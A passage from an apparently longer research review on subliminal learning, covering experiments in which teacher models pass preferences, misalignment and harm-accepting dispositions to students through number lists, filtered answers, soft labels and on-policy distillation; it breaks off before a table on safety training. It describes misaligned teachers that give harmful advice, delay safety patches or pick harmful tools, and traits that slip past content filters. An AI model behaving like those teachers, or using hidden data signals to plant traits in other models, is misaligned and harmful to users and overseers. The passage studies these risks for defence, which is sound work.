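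They also found that transfer doesn't depend on random sampling, so a teacher can pass on a trait by always writing its top choice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that top choices worked best for cats, while higher temperatures worked better for eagles. They suggest that a teacher that strongly favors one number shows this most clearly by writing it every time. If its preference is spread over several numbers, sampling shows the student more of them.

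Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why training on numbers should change which animal a model names. An experiment without a teacher, reported in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), helps explain this. Long and Paulo started with lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated whether training on each number would push Llama-3.2-1B towards or away from answering "elephant". They then trained a new student, leaving out of the loss the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from "elephant". The student answered "elephant" 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. Leaving out the numbers that pushed hardest towards "elephant" cut the rate to almost zero, and leaving out random numbers barely changed it.

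Many numbers appear to have a slight effect on the preference. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated influence and left out a different tenth each time. The elephant rate rose steadily across the ten groups, from 1% to 50%. A teacher could therefore pass on a trait by producing numbers whose effects add up in its favour. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds.

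### Number frequencies

If single numbers have such effects, a student might need only the frequencies with which its teacher writes them. Tang and colleagues tested this by counting the first number in each of 10,000 lists from a teacher with an animal preference. They then took lists written by the unaltered base model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new lists kept the teacher's frequencies but had no connection to the prompt or to the preceding numbers. The share of transfer that survived is

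$$\text{retention} = \frac{p_{\text{resampled}} - p_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{control}}}$$

where each $p$ is the student's average probability for the animal. For dogs in Pythia-160M, the three probabilities were 45.9% (resampled), 73.0% (real) and 1.1% (control), so retention was 62%. It ranged from 40% to 92% across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, but only from 5% to 36% for elephants in four versions of OLMo-1B, another small open model.

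Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. When Tang and colleagues randomly shuffled the frequencies among numbers with equally many digits, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six tests.

The high Pythia figures partly reflect unusual data. The teachers had learned to stop after naming an animal, and this habit carried over to their number lists, which averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers. Lists that short have almost no order for resampling to destroy. The resampled lists also had about ten numbers each, which gave the student more draws from the teacher's frequencies. When Tang and colleagues cut them to one number, retention for dogs fell from 62% to 29%. For twelve other teachers that preferred dogs and wrote longer lists, retention with full-length resampled lists averaged only 11%.

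These lower figures are closer to the results from larger, instruction-tuned models, where shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the transfer. Number frequencies alone can evidently carry a trait, but in many models most of the signal depends on which number follows which context.

### Steering vectors

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a preference for an animal and a choice of number become connected inside the model. A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Let $h(s, x)$ be the activations for system prompt $s$ and number prompt $x$. The shifts in the teacher and the student are

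$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

On this account, an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations even while the teacher is writing numbers. The shift makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and has arbitrary side effects on which numbers it chooses. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the side effects. A student that starts with the same weights can reproduce those side effects by learning a similar shift, which makes it favour cats too. The side effects are different in a different model, so training it on the same numbers doesn't produce the same shift.

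Blank and colleagues tested this process in both the teacher and the student. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, students did acquire it. In trained students, undoing the shift along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the acquired behaviour, so the shift explains much but not all of the effect.

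The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the better an animal's vector steered the original model, the more the preference for that animal tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and none of those preferences transferred. Students also learned random vectors, but showed no recognisable change in behaviour.

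Tang and colleagues later compared 102 Pythia-160M teachers that preferred dogs. Teachers whose vectors steered well passed on more of the preference, but this link disappeared once they adjusted for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs. Because all the teachers had the same preference, the test doesn't rule out the differences that Blank and colleagues found between animals.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted teachers. The steered teachers' students learned a shift that closely matched the teacher's vector, at the same layer. The prompted teachers' students learned no such shift, although they acquired the preference at least as well. One possible reason is that the two studies used different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats",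 while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt caused during number writing. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

They did find support for the idea of arbitrary side effects. Adding random noise to the weights of the starting model shared by teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They infer that datasets from teachers with similar traits, such as a love of tigers and a love of lions, need not resemble each other.

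The side effects don't seem completely arbitrary. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one trait's data changed a student's probabilities for 30 possible answers. The probabilities of similar traits tended to rise together. For instance, training on data from a teacher that favored emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, so a test for that exact trait can miss much of what the student acquired.

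Zhao and Zhong also compared several explanations on the same data. The table shows how well three measures correlated with transfer between every pair of traits in Qwen2.5-7B when students trained on sampled two-digit numbers.

| Measure | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the teacher's activation shift to the original model | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
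| Similarity of the two traits' effects on number probabilities | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Entanglement between the teacher's numbers and the answer | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Steering does best in every category and entanglement does worst. But steering's correlation of 0.35 to 0.80 means it accounts for only 12% to 64% of the variation.

### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer can instil a trait by selecting existing text, without having a teacher write any. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the method and repeats it. The starting point is ordinary preference data, in which each prompt $x_i$ has a preferred reply $y_i^+$ and a rejected reply $y_i^-$. The teacher scores each pair with and without a system prompt $s^*$ that describes the trait:

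$$w_i = \log\frac{p(y_i^+ \mid x_i, s^*)}{p(y_i^- \mid x_i, s^*)} - \log\frac{p(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{p(y_i^- \mid x_i)}$$

A high score means the system prompt makes the teacher favour the preferred reply more strongly. The developer keeps the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores and trains the student to make the preferred replies more likely than the rejected ones. Although the student never receives the system prompt, the student showed more of the trait than both the original model and a student trained on randomly chosen pairs.

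The explanation assumes that a model's log-probabilities are approximately linear, in the sense that

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \psi(s)^\top \phi(x, y)$$

where the vector $\psi(s)$ depends only on the system prompt and $\phi(x,y)$ only on the prompt and reply. Writing $\psi_0$ for the case without a system prompt, the score becomes

$$w_i \approx \big(\psi(s^*) - \psi_0\big)^\top \big(\phi(x_i, y_i^+) - \phi(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

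Each selected pair therefore differs slightly in the direction associated with the trait. Training on thousands of these pairs moves the student in that direction, until it behaves somewhat as if it had received the system prompt. Like the steering account, this account treats a system prompt as a direction in which a model can move, but it connects that direction to replies in ordinary language.

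Ordinary replies can carry shades of meaning that many models interpret similarly. This may be why the selected data also works on students with different base models, whereas number lists seldom work on such students. The method is good evidence that individually harmless examples can together give a student a trait, but it is weaker evidence about how the trait passes through numbers.

### Low-rank adapters and optimisers

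Most of these experiments trained the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Full fine-tuning changes every weight directly.

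Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. When the teacher favoured wolves, the student answered "wolf" 21% of the time at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The best rank depended on the animal, and the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Preferences for eagles and owls transferred well at rank 64, so some of the animals that failed in Cloud and colleagues' Qwen experiments may have needed a different rank.

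The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. A student trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", named the wolf 50% of the time. With an empty prompt at test time, the rate was 13%. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that transfer roughly halved when the student's training context left out the random example numbers that the teacher had been asked to continue.

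Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. They added that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lacks this scaling, so a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominate training and outweigh the weak push towards the teacher's vector.

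Tang and colleagues' experiments contradict both claims of necessity. They trained Pythia-160M students on number lists from a dog-loving teacher and a lion-loving teacher, and tried a range of learning rates for each method.

| Weights trained | Adam (AdamW version) | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | Transfer | Transfer, at least as strong |
| All weights | None at any of eight learning rates | Transfer, but weaker than with LoRA |

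With LoRA, the best learning rate for SGD was several hundred times the best rate for Adam, so a test of SGD at a normal rate could easily miss the effect. However, Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's success with tuned SGD. Full fine-tuning with Adam may not prevent the transfer of traits either. Tang and colleagues cite one study in which a trait passed on when the training used far more data, and another in which this happened when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector.

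Tang and colleagues' experiments show that subliminal learning can occur without LoRA or Adam, but the students that acquired the trait became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss on it rose by about 1 to 4 nats, which multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between 2.7 and 55. Developers would not accept this much damage in a useful model, so the risk in ordinary training without LoRA or Adam may still be much lower.

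### Whether teacher and student need the same base model

Cloud and colleagues failed to pass traits between unrelated models, which suggested that the student must start from the teacher's base model. To test this, Tang and colleagues used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their initialisation (the random weights before pretraining) or the order of their pretraining data. For each pair of base models, they trained students with many settings and compared them with controls trained on numbers from the unaltered teacher.

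They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than the best control for that pair did. The last column of the table gives the median gain among those students, each compared with the control trained with the same settings.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
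| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialisation, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
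| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain the smaller percentages. When initialisation and data order both differed, 5,010 of 26,879 Pythia students beat every control. When Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned which runs counted as controls, 95% of the reshuffles produced at most about 586 such students. A few pairs also showed large gains, up to 61 points in this group and 19 points between Pythia and OLMo.

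The medians overstate the effect in a typical run because they exclude every run that failed to beat the best control. This makes little difference for the same Pythia model, where only 3% of runs failed. But when initialisation and data order both differed, 81% failed, so the 0.8-point median is based on only the remaining 19%.

The mix of animals also distorts the comparison. Dogs transferred most strongly, and they made up 63% of the successful runs with a shared initialisation but only 19% of those where both properties differed. For dogs alone, the medians are 10.4 and 5.6 points, a much smaller ratio than the 6.0 and 0.8 for all animals. For pigs, both medians are 0.4 points.

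Tang and colleagues also compared average gains across all runs, including failures, with matching training settings. For dogs, students from the teacher's own base model gained 45 points more than students that shared neither initialisation nor data order. Sharing only the initialisation added about 7 points, and in OLMo it made no detectable difference. Most of the advantage therefore comes from having the same finished weights. The researchers also retrained Pythia-160M on different hardware, with the same initialisation, data order and training software version. Transfer between the original and the copy was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

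A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger and more reliable, but it isn't required. Most of Cloud and colleagues' negative results are compatible with this, because they averaged a handful of runs per pair of models and could easily have missed an effect that is usually small. Tang and colleagues did thousands of runs, some with 20 passes through the data. Transfer between different Pythia models was still growing after 20 passes, although the students were also getting worse at predicting ordinary text. In OLMo, the training did little damage, and students whose base model differed from the teacher's still acquired the preference.

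Models also differ in how well they pass on a trait and how readily they acquire one. Tang and colleagues distilled between checkpoints from different stages of Pythia's pretraining. Multiplying one value for the teacher's checkpoint by another for the student's, with a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. Some checkpoints were effective teachers but poor students. Weak transfer to one student is therefore poor evidence that a teacher's text is harmless to others. In 2 of 72 Pythia comparisons, a student with a different base model from the teacher's acquired more of the preference than a student with the same base model, after both were trained on the same numbers.

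## Soft labels against hard labels on the same trait

The students in the number experiments were trained only on text their teachers wrote. A teacher's full probabilities contain much more information about its traits, so a developer might hope to limit what a student inherits by training it on sampled text instead. How much protection this gives depends on whether sampling removes the evidence of a trait or only makes it noisier.

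### Sampled tokens as noisy readings

Suppose a trait raises a teacher's probability for a token from 0.50 to 0.52. A soft label shows the change at once, but a student that trains on sampled tokens can only pick it up from how often the token appears. After $n$ draws, the standard error of that frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A difference of $\delta$ reaches two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{4\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

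The formula gives about 2,500 draws to tell a probability of 0.52 from 0.50. Detecting a change in a rare token takes far more draws. If a trait doubles the probability of an animal's name from one in a million to two in a million, it takes about 4 million.

The same noise enters the gradient. Let $e_y$ be a list with a 1 for the sampled token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The hard-label gradient with respect to the student's logits is $q - e_y$, and its average over the teacher's samples is

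$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\,q - e_y\,] = q - p$$

which is the soft-label gradient. In the example, each draw adds noise of about 0.5 to a gradient in which the trait accounts for only 0.02. Over many tokens the noise averages out and the trait's contribution remains. Because the tokens come from different contexts, this works only if the trait pushes the student's weights in a fairly consistent direction across them.

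*Sparse Logit Sampling* compared sampling tokens from the teacher's distribution with truncating it to the top tokens. With 12 tokens sampled at each position, the gradient for a whole batch pointed 4° away from the full-distribution gradient. With truncation, it was 58° away for the top 12 tokens and 30° away for the top 300. More data reduces the error from sampling but not the error from truncation.

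Keeping only the top choice is the most extreme truncation. If a trait raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, the student gets the same label in both cases, and more data won't reveal the difference. But if a trait raises a token from 0.49 to 0.51, past its only rival, the label changes every time. Keeping only the top choice therefore hides most small differences and exaggerates the few that change which token ranks first. This is how a teacher that always writes its top choice can still pass on a trait.

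If sampling only slows the transfer of a trait, more samples should strengthen the trait in the student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They used a system prompt to make the teacher malicious, and trained students on text from it that contained only numbers. Students trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples gave unsafe answers to 10.7%, 23.0% and 33.7% of test prompts, compared with 2.0% for a control.

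Tests of simple preferences kept the total number of training examples at 60,000 and varied how many were distinct. More distinct examples produced stronger preferences, so the effect came from fresh samples and not just from longer training. Small datasets also passed on the trait less precisely, so a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that favoured lions. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite animal gained more than any other candidate for only 2 of the 16 animals tested, compared with 14 of 16 when there were 40,000 examples. A small trial run can therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

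A trait can also pass between model families if the student trains on enough samples. Dong and colleagues instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as one of five models, then trained a Gemma student on text that never named any of them. After at most 100,000 examples, the student ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases.

### The same misaligned teachers under three methods

Askin and colleagues compared soft and hard labels more directly. They fine-tuned each teacher on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student was the original, aligned model, and it trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 subjects. There were three methods:

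- **Sampled text.** The teacher wrote five answers to each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered out any that were not clearly aligned and coherent, and the student trained on the rest.
- **Full distributions.** The student trained on the same filtered answers but matched the teacher's whole distribution at every position, using forward KL.
- **On-policy.** The student wrote the answers, and the teacher supplied only its probability for each token the student had written.

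All three methods used the same prompts, batch size and number of training steps, and the researchers reported each method's result at the best of six learning rates. Gemini scored the students' answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for being safe, truthful and helpful.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' was 83.3%. In the last column, mathematics questions replaced the general prompts.

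| Method | General prompts | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Full distributions | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On general prompts, training on full distributions moved the student's misalignment rate 85% of the way from the original model's rate to the teachers', and training on sampled text moved it 66% of the way. Hard labels therefore reduced the inherited misalignment by about a fifth compared with soft labels.

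The 31.8% figure comes from all 7,500 mathematics questions. In a separate test on 2,000 of them, the same method gave 28.0%. Most of the difference comes from the teacher trained on harmful sports advice, whose students had rates of 38.8% with all the questions and 26.8% with 2,000. Gaps of a few points between methods on mathematics therefore deserve little weight.

Changing the subject of the prompts had a larger effect than changing the labels. With full distributions, switching to mathematics prompts cut the increase over the original model from 65 points to 25, even though the mathematics data had over six times as many answers and training ran for twice as many steps. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematics answers contain fewer divergence tokens because they give the teacher fewer chances to behave differently from an aligned model.

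A wider comparison used twelve teachers for each of three models and tested every student in all twelve areas. The averages are lower because most tests were outside the area where the teacher had learned to misbehave.

| Model | Sampled text | On-policy | Full distributions | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% | 49.8% |
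| OLMo-3-7B | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |

Sampled text passed on the trait least in all three models, at rates 25% to 32% below those for full distributions. The other two methods passed it on at about the same rate.

On-policy training did surprisingly well, given that the student never saw the teacher's text or its full distribution. One explanation is the sampling argument. If the teacher's probability for a token is 0.52 instead of 0.50, the on-policy training signal is about 0.04 higher every time that token appears, so the student doesn't have to infer the difference from frequencies. Askin and colleagues add that the teacher scores the kind of text the student already tends to write, which may make its guidance more effective.

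Another possibility is that the student occasionally wrote a harmful answer and the teacher reinforced it. In a test of this, Gemini removed misaligned answers before each update, leaving 80% to 85% of the student's text. After three passes through the prompts, the misalignment rates with and without the filter were 39.6% and 39.3% for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo. The teacher's scores on acceptable answers were evidently enough to pass on the misalignment. *Imprinting* (2026) describes a related shift in students of a teacher that accepts harm.

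### Separating the teacher from the text

When a student trains on sampled text, the teacher's writing is the only signal, but soft labels allow one model to write the text while another, the teacher, supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues used this to test whether the writer or the teacher determines what the student learns. They took one Qwen3-14B model misaligned on medical tutoring and another misaligned on summarising sports texts, and tried each as teacher and as writer. The table shows the students' misalignment rates in four areas.

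| Teacher | Writer | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring model | Tutoring model | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Tutoring model | Summary model | 61.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% | 26.5% |
| Summary model | Tutoring model | 5.0% | 20.8% | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Summary model | Summary model | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

Which model wrote the text made little difference, even when it came from a different family than the teacher. Students of Qwen teachers had an average rate of 62.4% when Qwen wrote the text and about 59% to 60% when Llama or OLMo did. Text from the aligned original model worked about as well as the teacher's own. Changing the teacher, however, changed the whole pattern of results.

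Even soft labels on correct solutions to mathematics problems could pass on some of the misalignment. When misaligned Llama teachers supplied soft labels for the solutions that came with the questions, the students' average misalignment rate was 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teachers wrote the solutions. Harmless training text is therefore not evidence that a student trained on soft labels will be free of misalignment.

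The same separation can help a developer. Askin and colleagues used the original, aligned model as the teacher for students that were already misaligned. All three methods brought misalignment on the general prompts close to its original level. Training on full distributions reduced the rate from 75.3% to 0.4% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% for Qwen.

They then repeated the full-distribution test on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned the students when used as hard labels. Training on an aligned teacher's soft labels for this text still lowered the rates, to 3.3% for Llama and 0.4% for Qwen.

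Aligned teachers restored alignment almost completely, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain this, so the result may not hold for a student without such training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining and a student that had not. On-policy distillation made the student more resistant to attacks than off-policy distillation and largely preserved its usefulness. Off-policy distillation could leave the student less resistant than ordinary safety training would.

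### Animal preferences in the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues also found that soft labels pass on a trait quickly. Their students continued ordinary documents, and a filter for animal words removed about a quarter of the continuations. A language model later found references to the animal in 0.29% of the rest, compared with 0.09% for controls.

After 157 training steps, or about 5,000 continuations, every student already favoured the teacher's animal more than its control did. The median gain was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. It was highest after 20,000 to 60,000 continuations, at 16 to 43 points. By comparison, one pass through the data in the hard-label experiments used 10,000 number lists.

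The students also needed few distinct texts. With the number of training steps fixed, a few hundred texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. This fits the sampling argument, since repeating a sampled token adds no information about the teacher's probabilities, whereas a soft label already contains all of them.

These experiments differed in more than the type of label. The soft-label teachers learned their preference from invented documents that presented the animal as widely loved, while the hard-label teachers learned it from short statements such as "My favorite animal is the dog". The training text was different too. On-policy distillation also worked with a teacher from the hard-label experiments, so the type of teacher can't be the whole explanation. But the results don't show exactly how much the labels contributed.

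Soft labels also made a shared base model much less important than it had been with number lists, where it was a large advantage. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of different sizes and some from different families. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from a teacher built on the other model than from one built on its own. A likely reason is that soft labels include a probability for the word "bear" itself, which stands for the same word in any student with the same vocabulary.

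To test how much the word "bear" matters, Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's top K tokens in the loss. In Pythia-160M, the bear trait transferred most strongly with K between 5 and 30, and more strongly than with the full vocabulary. The fine-tuned teacher ranked bear-related tokens in its top 10 more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When "bear" is among the top K tokens, truncation raises the probability that the student learns to assign it.

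The researchers then removed 43 tokens for ten animals from both models' outputs before calculating the loss. With K = 10, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control level when teacher and student shared a base model. There was almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. The remaining effect may still come from related tokens, since words associated with bears could have been left in the loss. Madl's experiment with the word "seven" showed that related tokens can carry a preference.

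### Errors the student almost never makes

On-policy distillation does not always pass on more than training on sampled text does. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list of eight items one item early in about 20% of their answers. The students initially made this error in at most one of 808 answers. In the six pairs of models tested, students trained on the teacher's sampled text came to make the error about as often as the teacher. For on-policy students trained for 42 steps with forward KL, the error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points. With reverse KL, it rose by less than 0.05 points.

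Hard labels gave no protection here because the error appears in the text itself, much like a memorised record that the teacher writes out. Reverse KL helped because its update depends on how likely the student already is to make the error. Let $p$ and $q$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities of ending the list early. In a simple model with only two choices, the student's log-odds of making the error change at the rates

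$$\text{forward: } 2\eta\,(p-q), \qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,q(1-q)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.0007$, the forward rate is about 50 times the reverse rate. The formula did not accurately predict how fast real students learned, but an experiment supported the explanation. When the researchers enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at this one decision to the size of the forward-KL gradient, the error transferred in both pairs of models they tested.

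In some cases, reverse KL delayed the error rather than preventing it. When training lasted 210 steps instead of the original 42, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it. Qwen3 students that already made the error in 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. This may explain why reverse KL passed on so much misalignment in Askin and colleagues' experiments. Misalignment may involve small shifts in many choices that the student already makes often, while ending a list early is a single choice it almost never makes.

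### The cost in task performance

Sampled text lowered misalignment by roughly a fifth to a third compared with full distributions. Askin and colleagues matched the prompts and training steps but did not report how well the students learned a useful task, so it is unclear how much task learning was lost in exchange. Developers usually train until a model is good enough. If a student needs more sampled text to reach the same skill, the additional samples may also strengthen the trait, as Dong and colleagues found. At equal skill, the reduction could therefore be smaller than a fifth.

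In two studies, students predicted ordinary text less well when they were trained on truncated labels. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the student's loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, which is about 12% higher perplexity. Tang and colleagues found a larger effect when they kept only the teacher's top choice. The perplexity of a Pythia-410M student with a Pythia-160M teacher rose to 3.1 times its original level, compared with 1.7 times when the loss included every token. Pythia-160M students trained on top choices became so poor at predicting ordinary text that the researchers left them out of the results on transfer.

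Other studies disagree about whether truncation is harmful. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) cites several that found it harmless or even helpful, and one in which it kept 99.99% of the probability but removed tokens critical to decisions about using tools.

Few experiments compare what students inherit when they perform the task equally well. Li and colleagues made this comparison between forward and reverse KL, on ranking shopping results and writing database queries. For every forward-KL student that had picked up the teacher's error, they found a reverse-KL student that did the task about as well or better and made the error far less often. Both groups learned from soft labels, so a developer may be able to avoid some inherited errors while still training on the teacher's probabilities, at least in a short training run.

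The way a developer measures task performance can also hide what a student has inherited. When the Qwen3 students sampled their answers, they ended lists early about as often as the teacher did, but when they always chose the most likely token, nearly all their lists were valid.

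## Safety-relevant dispositions carried by ordinary task answers

*Imprinting* tests whether a teacher model's correct answers to ordinary questions can pass on how it weighs human safety against its other goals. Developers often keep only such answers when they distil a language model, which seems a sensible way to avoid passing on unwanted behaviour.

### Two teachers with the same correct answers

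The experimenters used 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings, to make two opposed teachers from Qwen3-32B. In one scenario, keeping a system online means delaying a safety patch. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to take the system offline and install the patch, while the harm-accepting teacher learned to delay it.

The researchers measured harm avoidance with ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and must choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided the risk in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The teachers' scores on knowledge tests barely changed.

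The teachers then answered science and other reasoning questions, and the experimenters kept the 6,943 questions that every version answered correctly at least once. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. All three students had different base models from the teacher, and two came from other developers. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between opposed teachers (points) |
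|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

The students also learned the task. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new science questions rose from 37% to at least 55% with every teacher. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite, so the gaps in the table are somewhat larger than usual.

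Ministral and Granite became more harm-avoidant even when they learned from the harm-accepting teacher, because both had started below its score of 24.9% and moved toward it. The harm-avoiding teacher's students were also more cautious when only property was at risk. In these scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B chose the practical option 85% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 95% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

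The effect was weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers differed in harm avoidance by 27 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers, but the gaps between their students were 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. The slightly smaller gap between these teachers can't explain much of the weaker transfer, and the experimenters did not find the cause.

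Students of the opposed teachers showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of compliance with harmful requests. But the teachers differed very little on these tests. On HarmBench, for example, the Qwen teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of requests. The result therefore can't show whether refusals are harder to pass on than harm avoidance.

Students' tool use differed somewhat depending on their teacher. When the approved tool kept failing, students could switch to one whose name and description showed it was harmful. Among scenarios in which the student called any tool, Qwen2.5-7B used the harmful one 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 26% after the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 75% and 68%, but which is higher depends on how unfinished scenarios are scored.

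### Masking, rewriting and on-policy training

The experimenters next looked for divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the text. Many were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and "hold" and "outcome" in the other teacher's.

Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions gave gaps of 27.1 and 26.1, and neither change significantly affected accuracy. The evidence is stronger for Granite, because one Qwen2.5-7B run had a gap of only 18.7 with no positions left out.

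Rewriting the answers did not remove the difference either. Each of the three original student models paraphrased all the teachers' answers, and the experimenters trained new students on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still more harm-avoidant, though the gap varied widely. It was 26.5 points when Granite rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.7 points when Ministral rewrote its own training data.

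The model that rewrote the teacher's answers also affected the student, Qwen2.5-7B. When Ministral, the least harm-avoidant of the three models, did the rewriting, the student became less harm-avoidant than it had been before distillation, no matter which teacher had written the original answers.

The disposition also transferred in an on-policy test, which used no teacher-written text. For Qwen2.5-7B, harm avoidance averaged 28.4% over three runs with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the averages were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are less than half the average gaps from teacher-written answers. But the on-policy runs used a much lower learning rate and untuned settings, so they are poor evidence that on-policy distillation is safer.

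### What later safety training changes

Developers often train a model further after distillation, so the experimenters also tested whether safety training removes the difference. They trained the students on 5,000 pairs of replies from a general safety dataset using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. The table compares students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the original Qwen3-32B.

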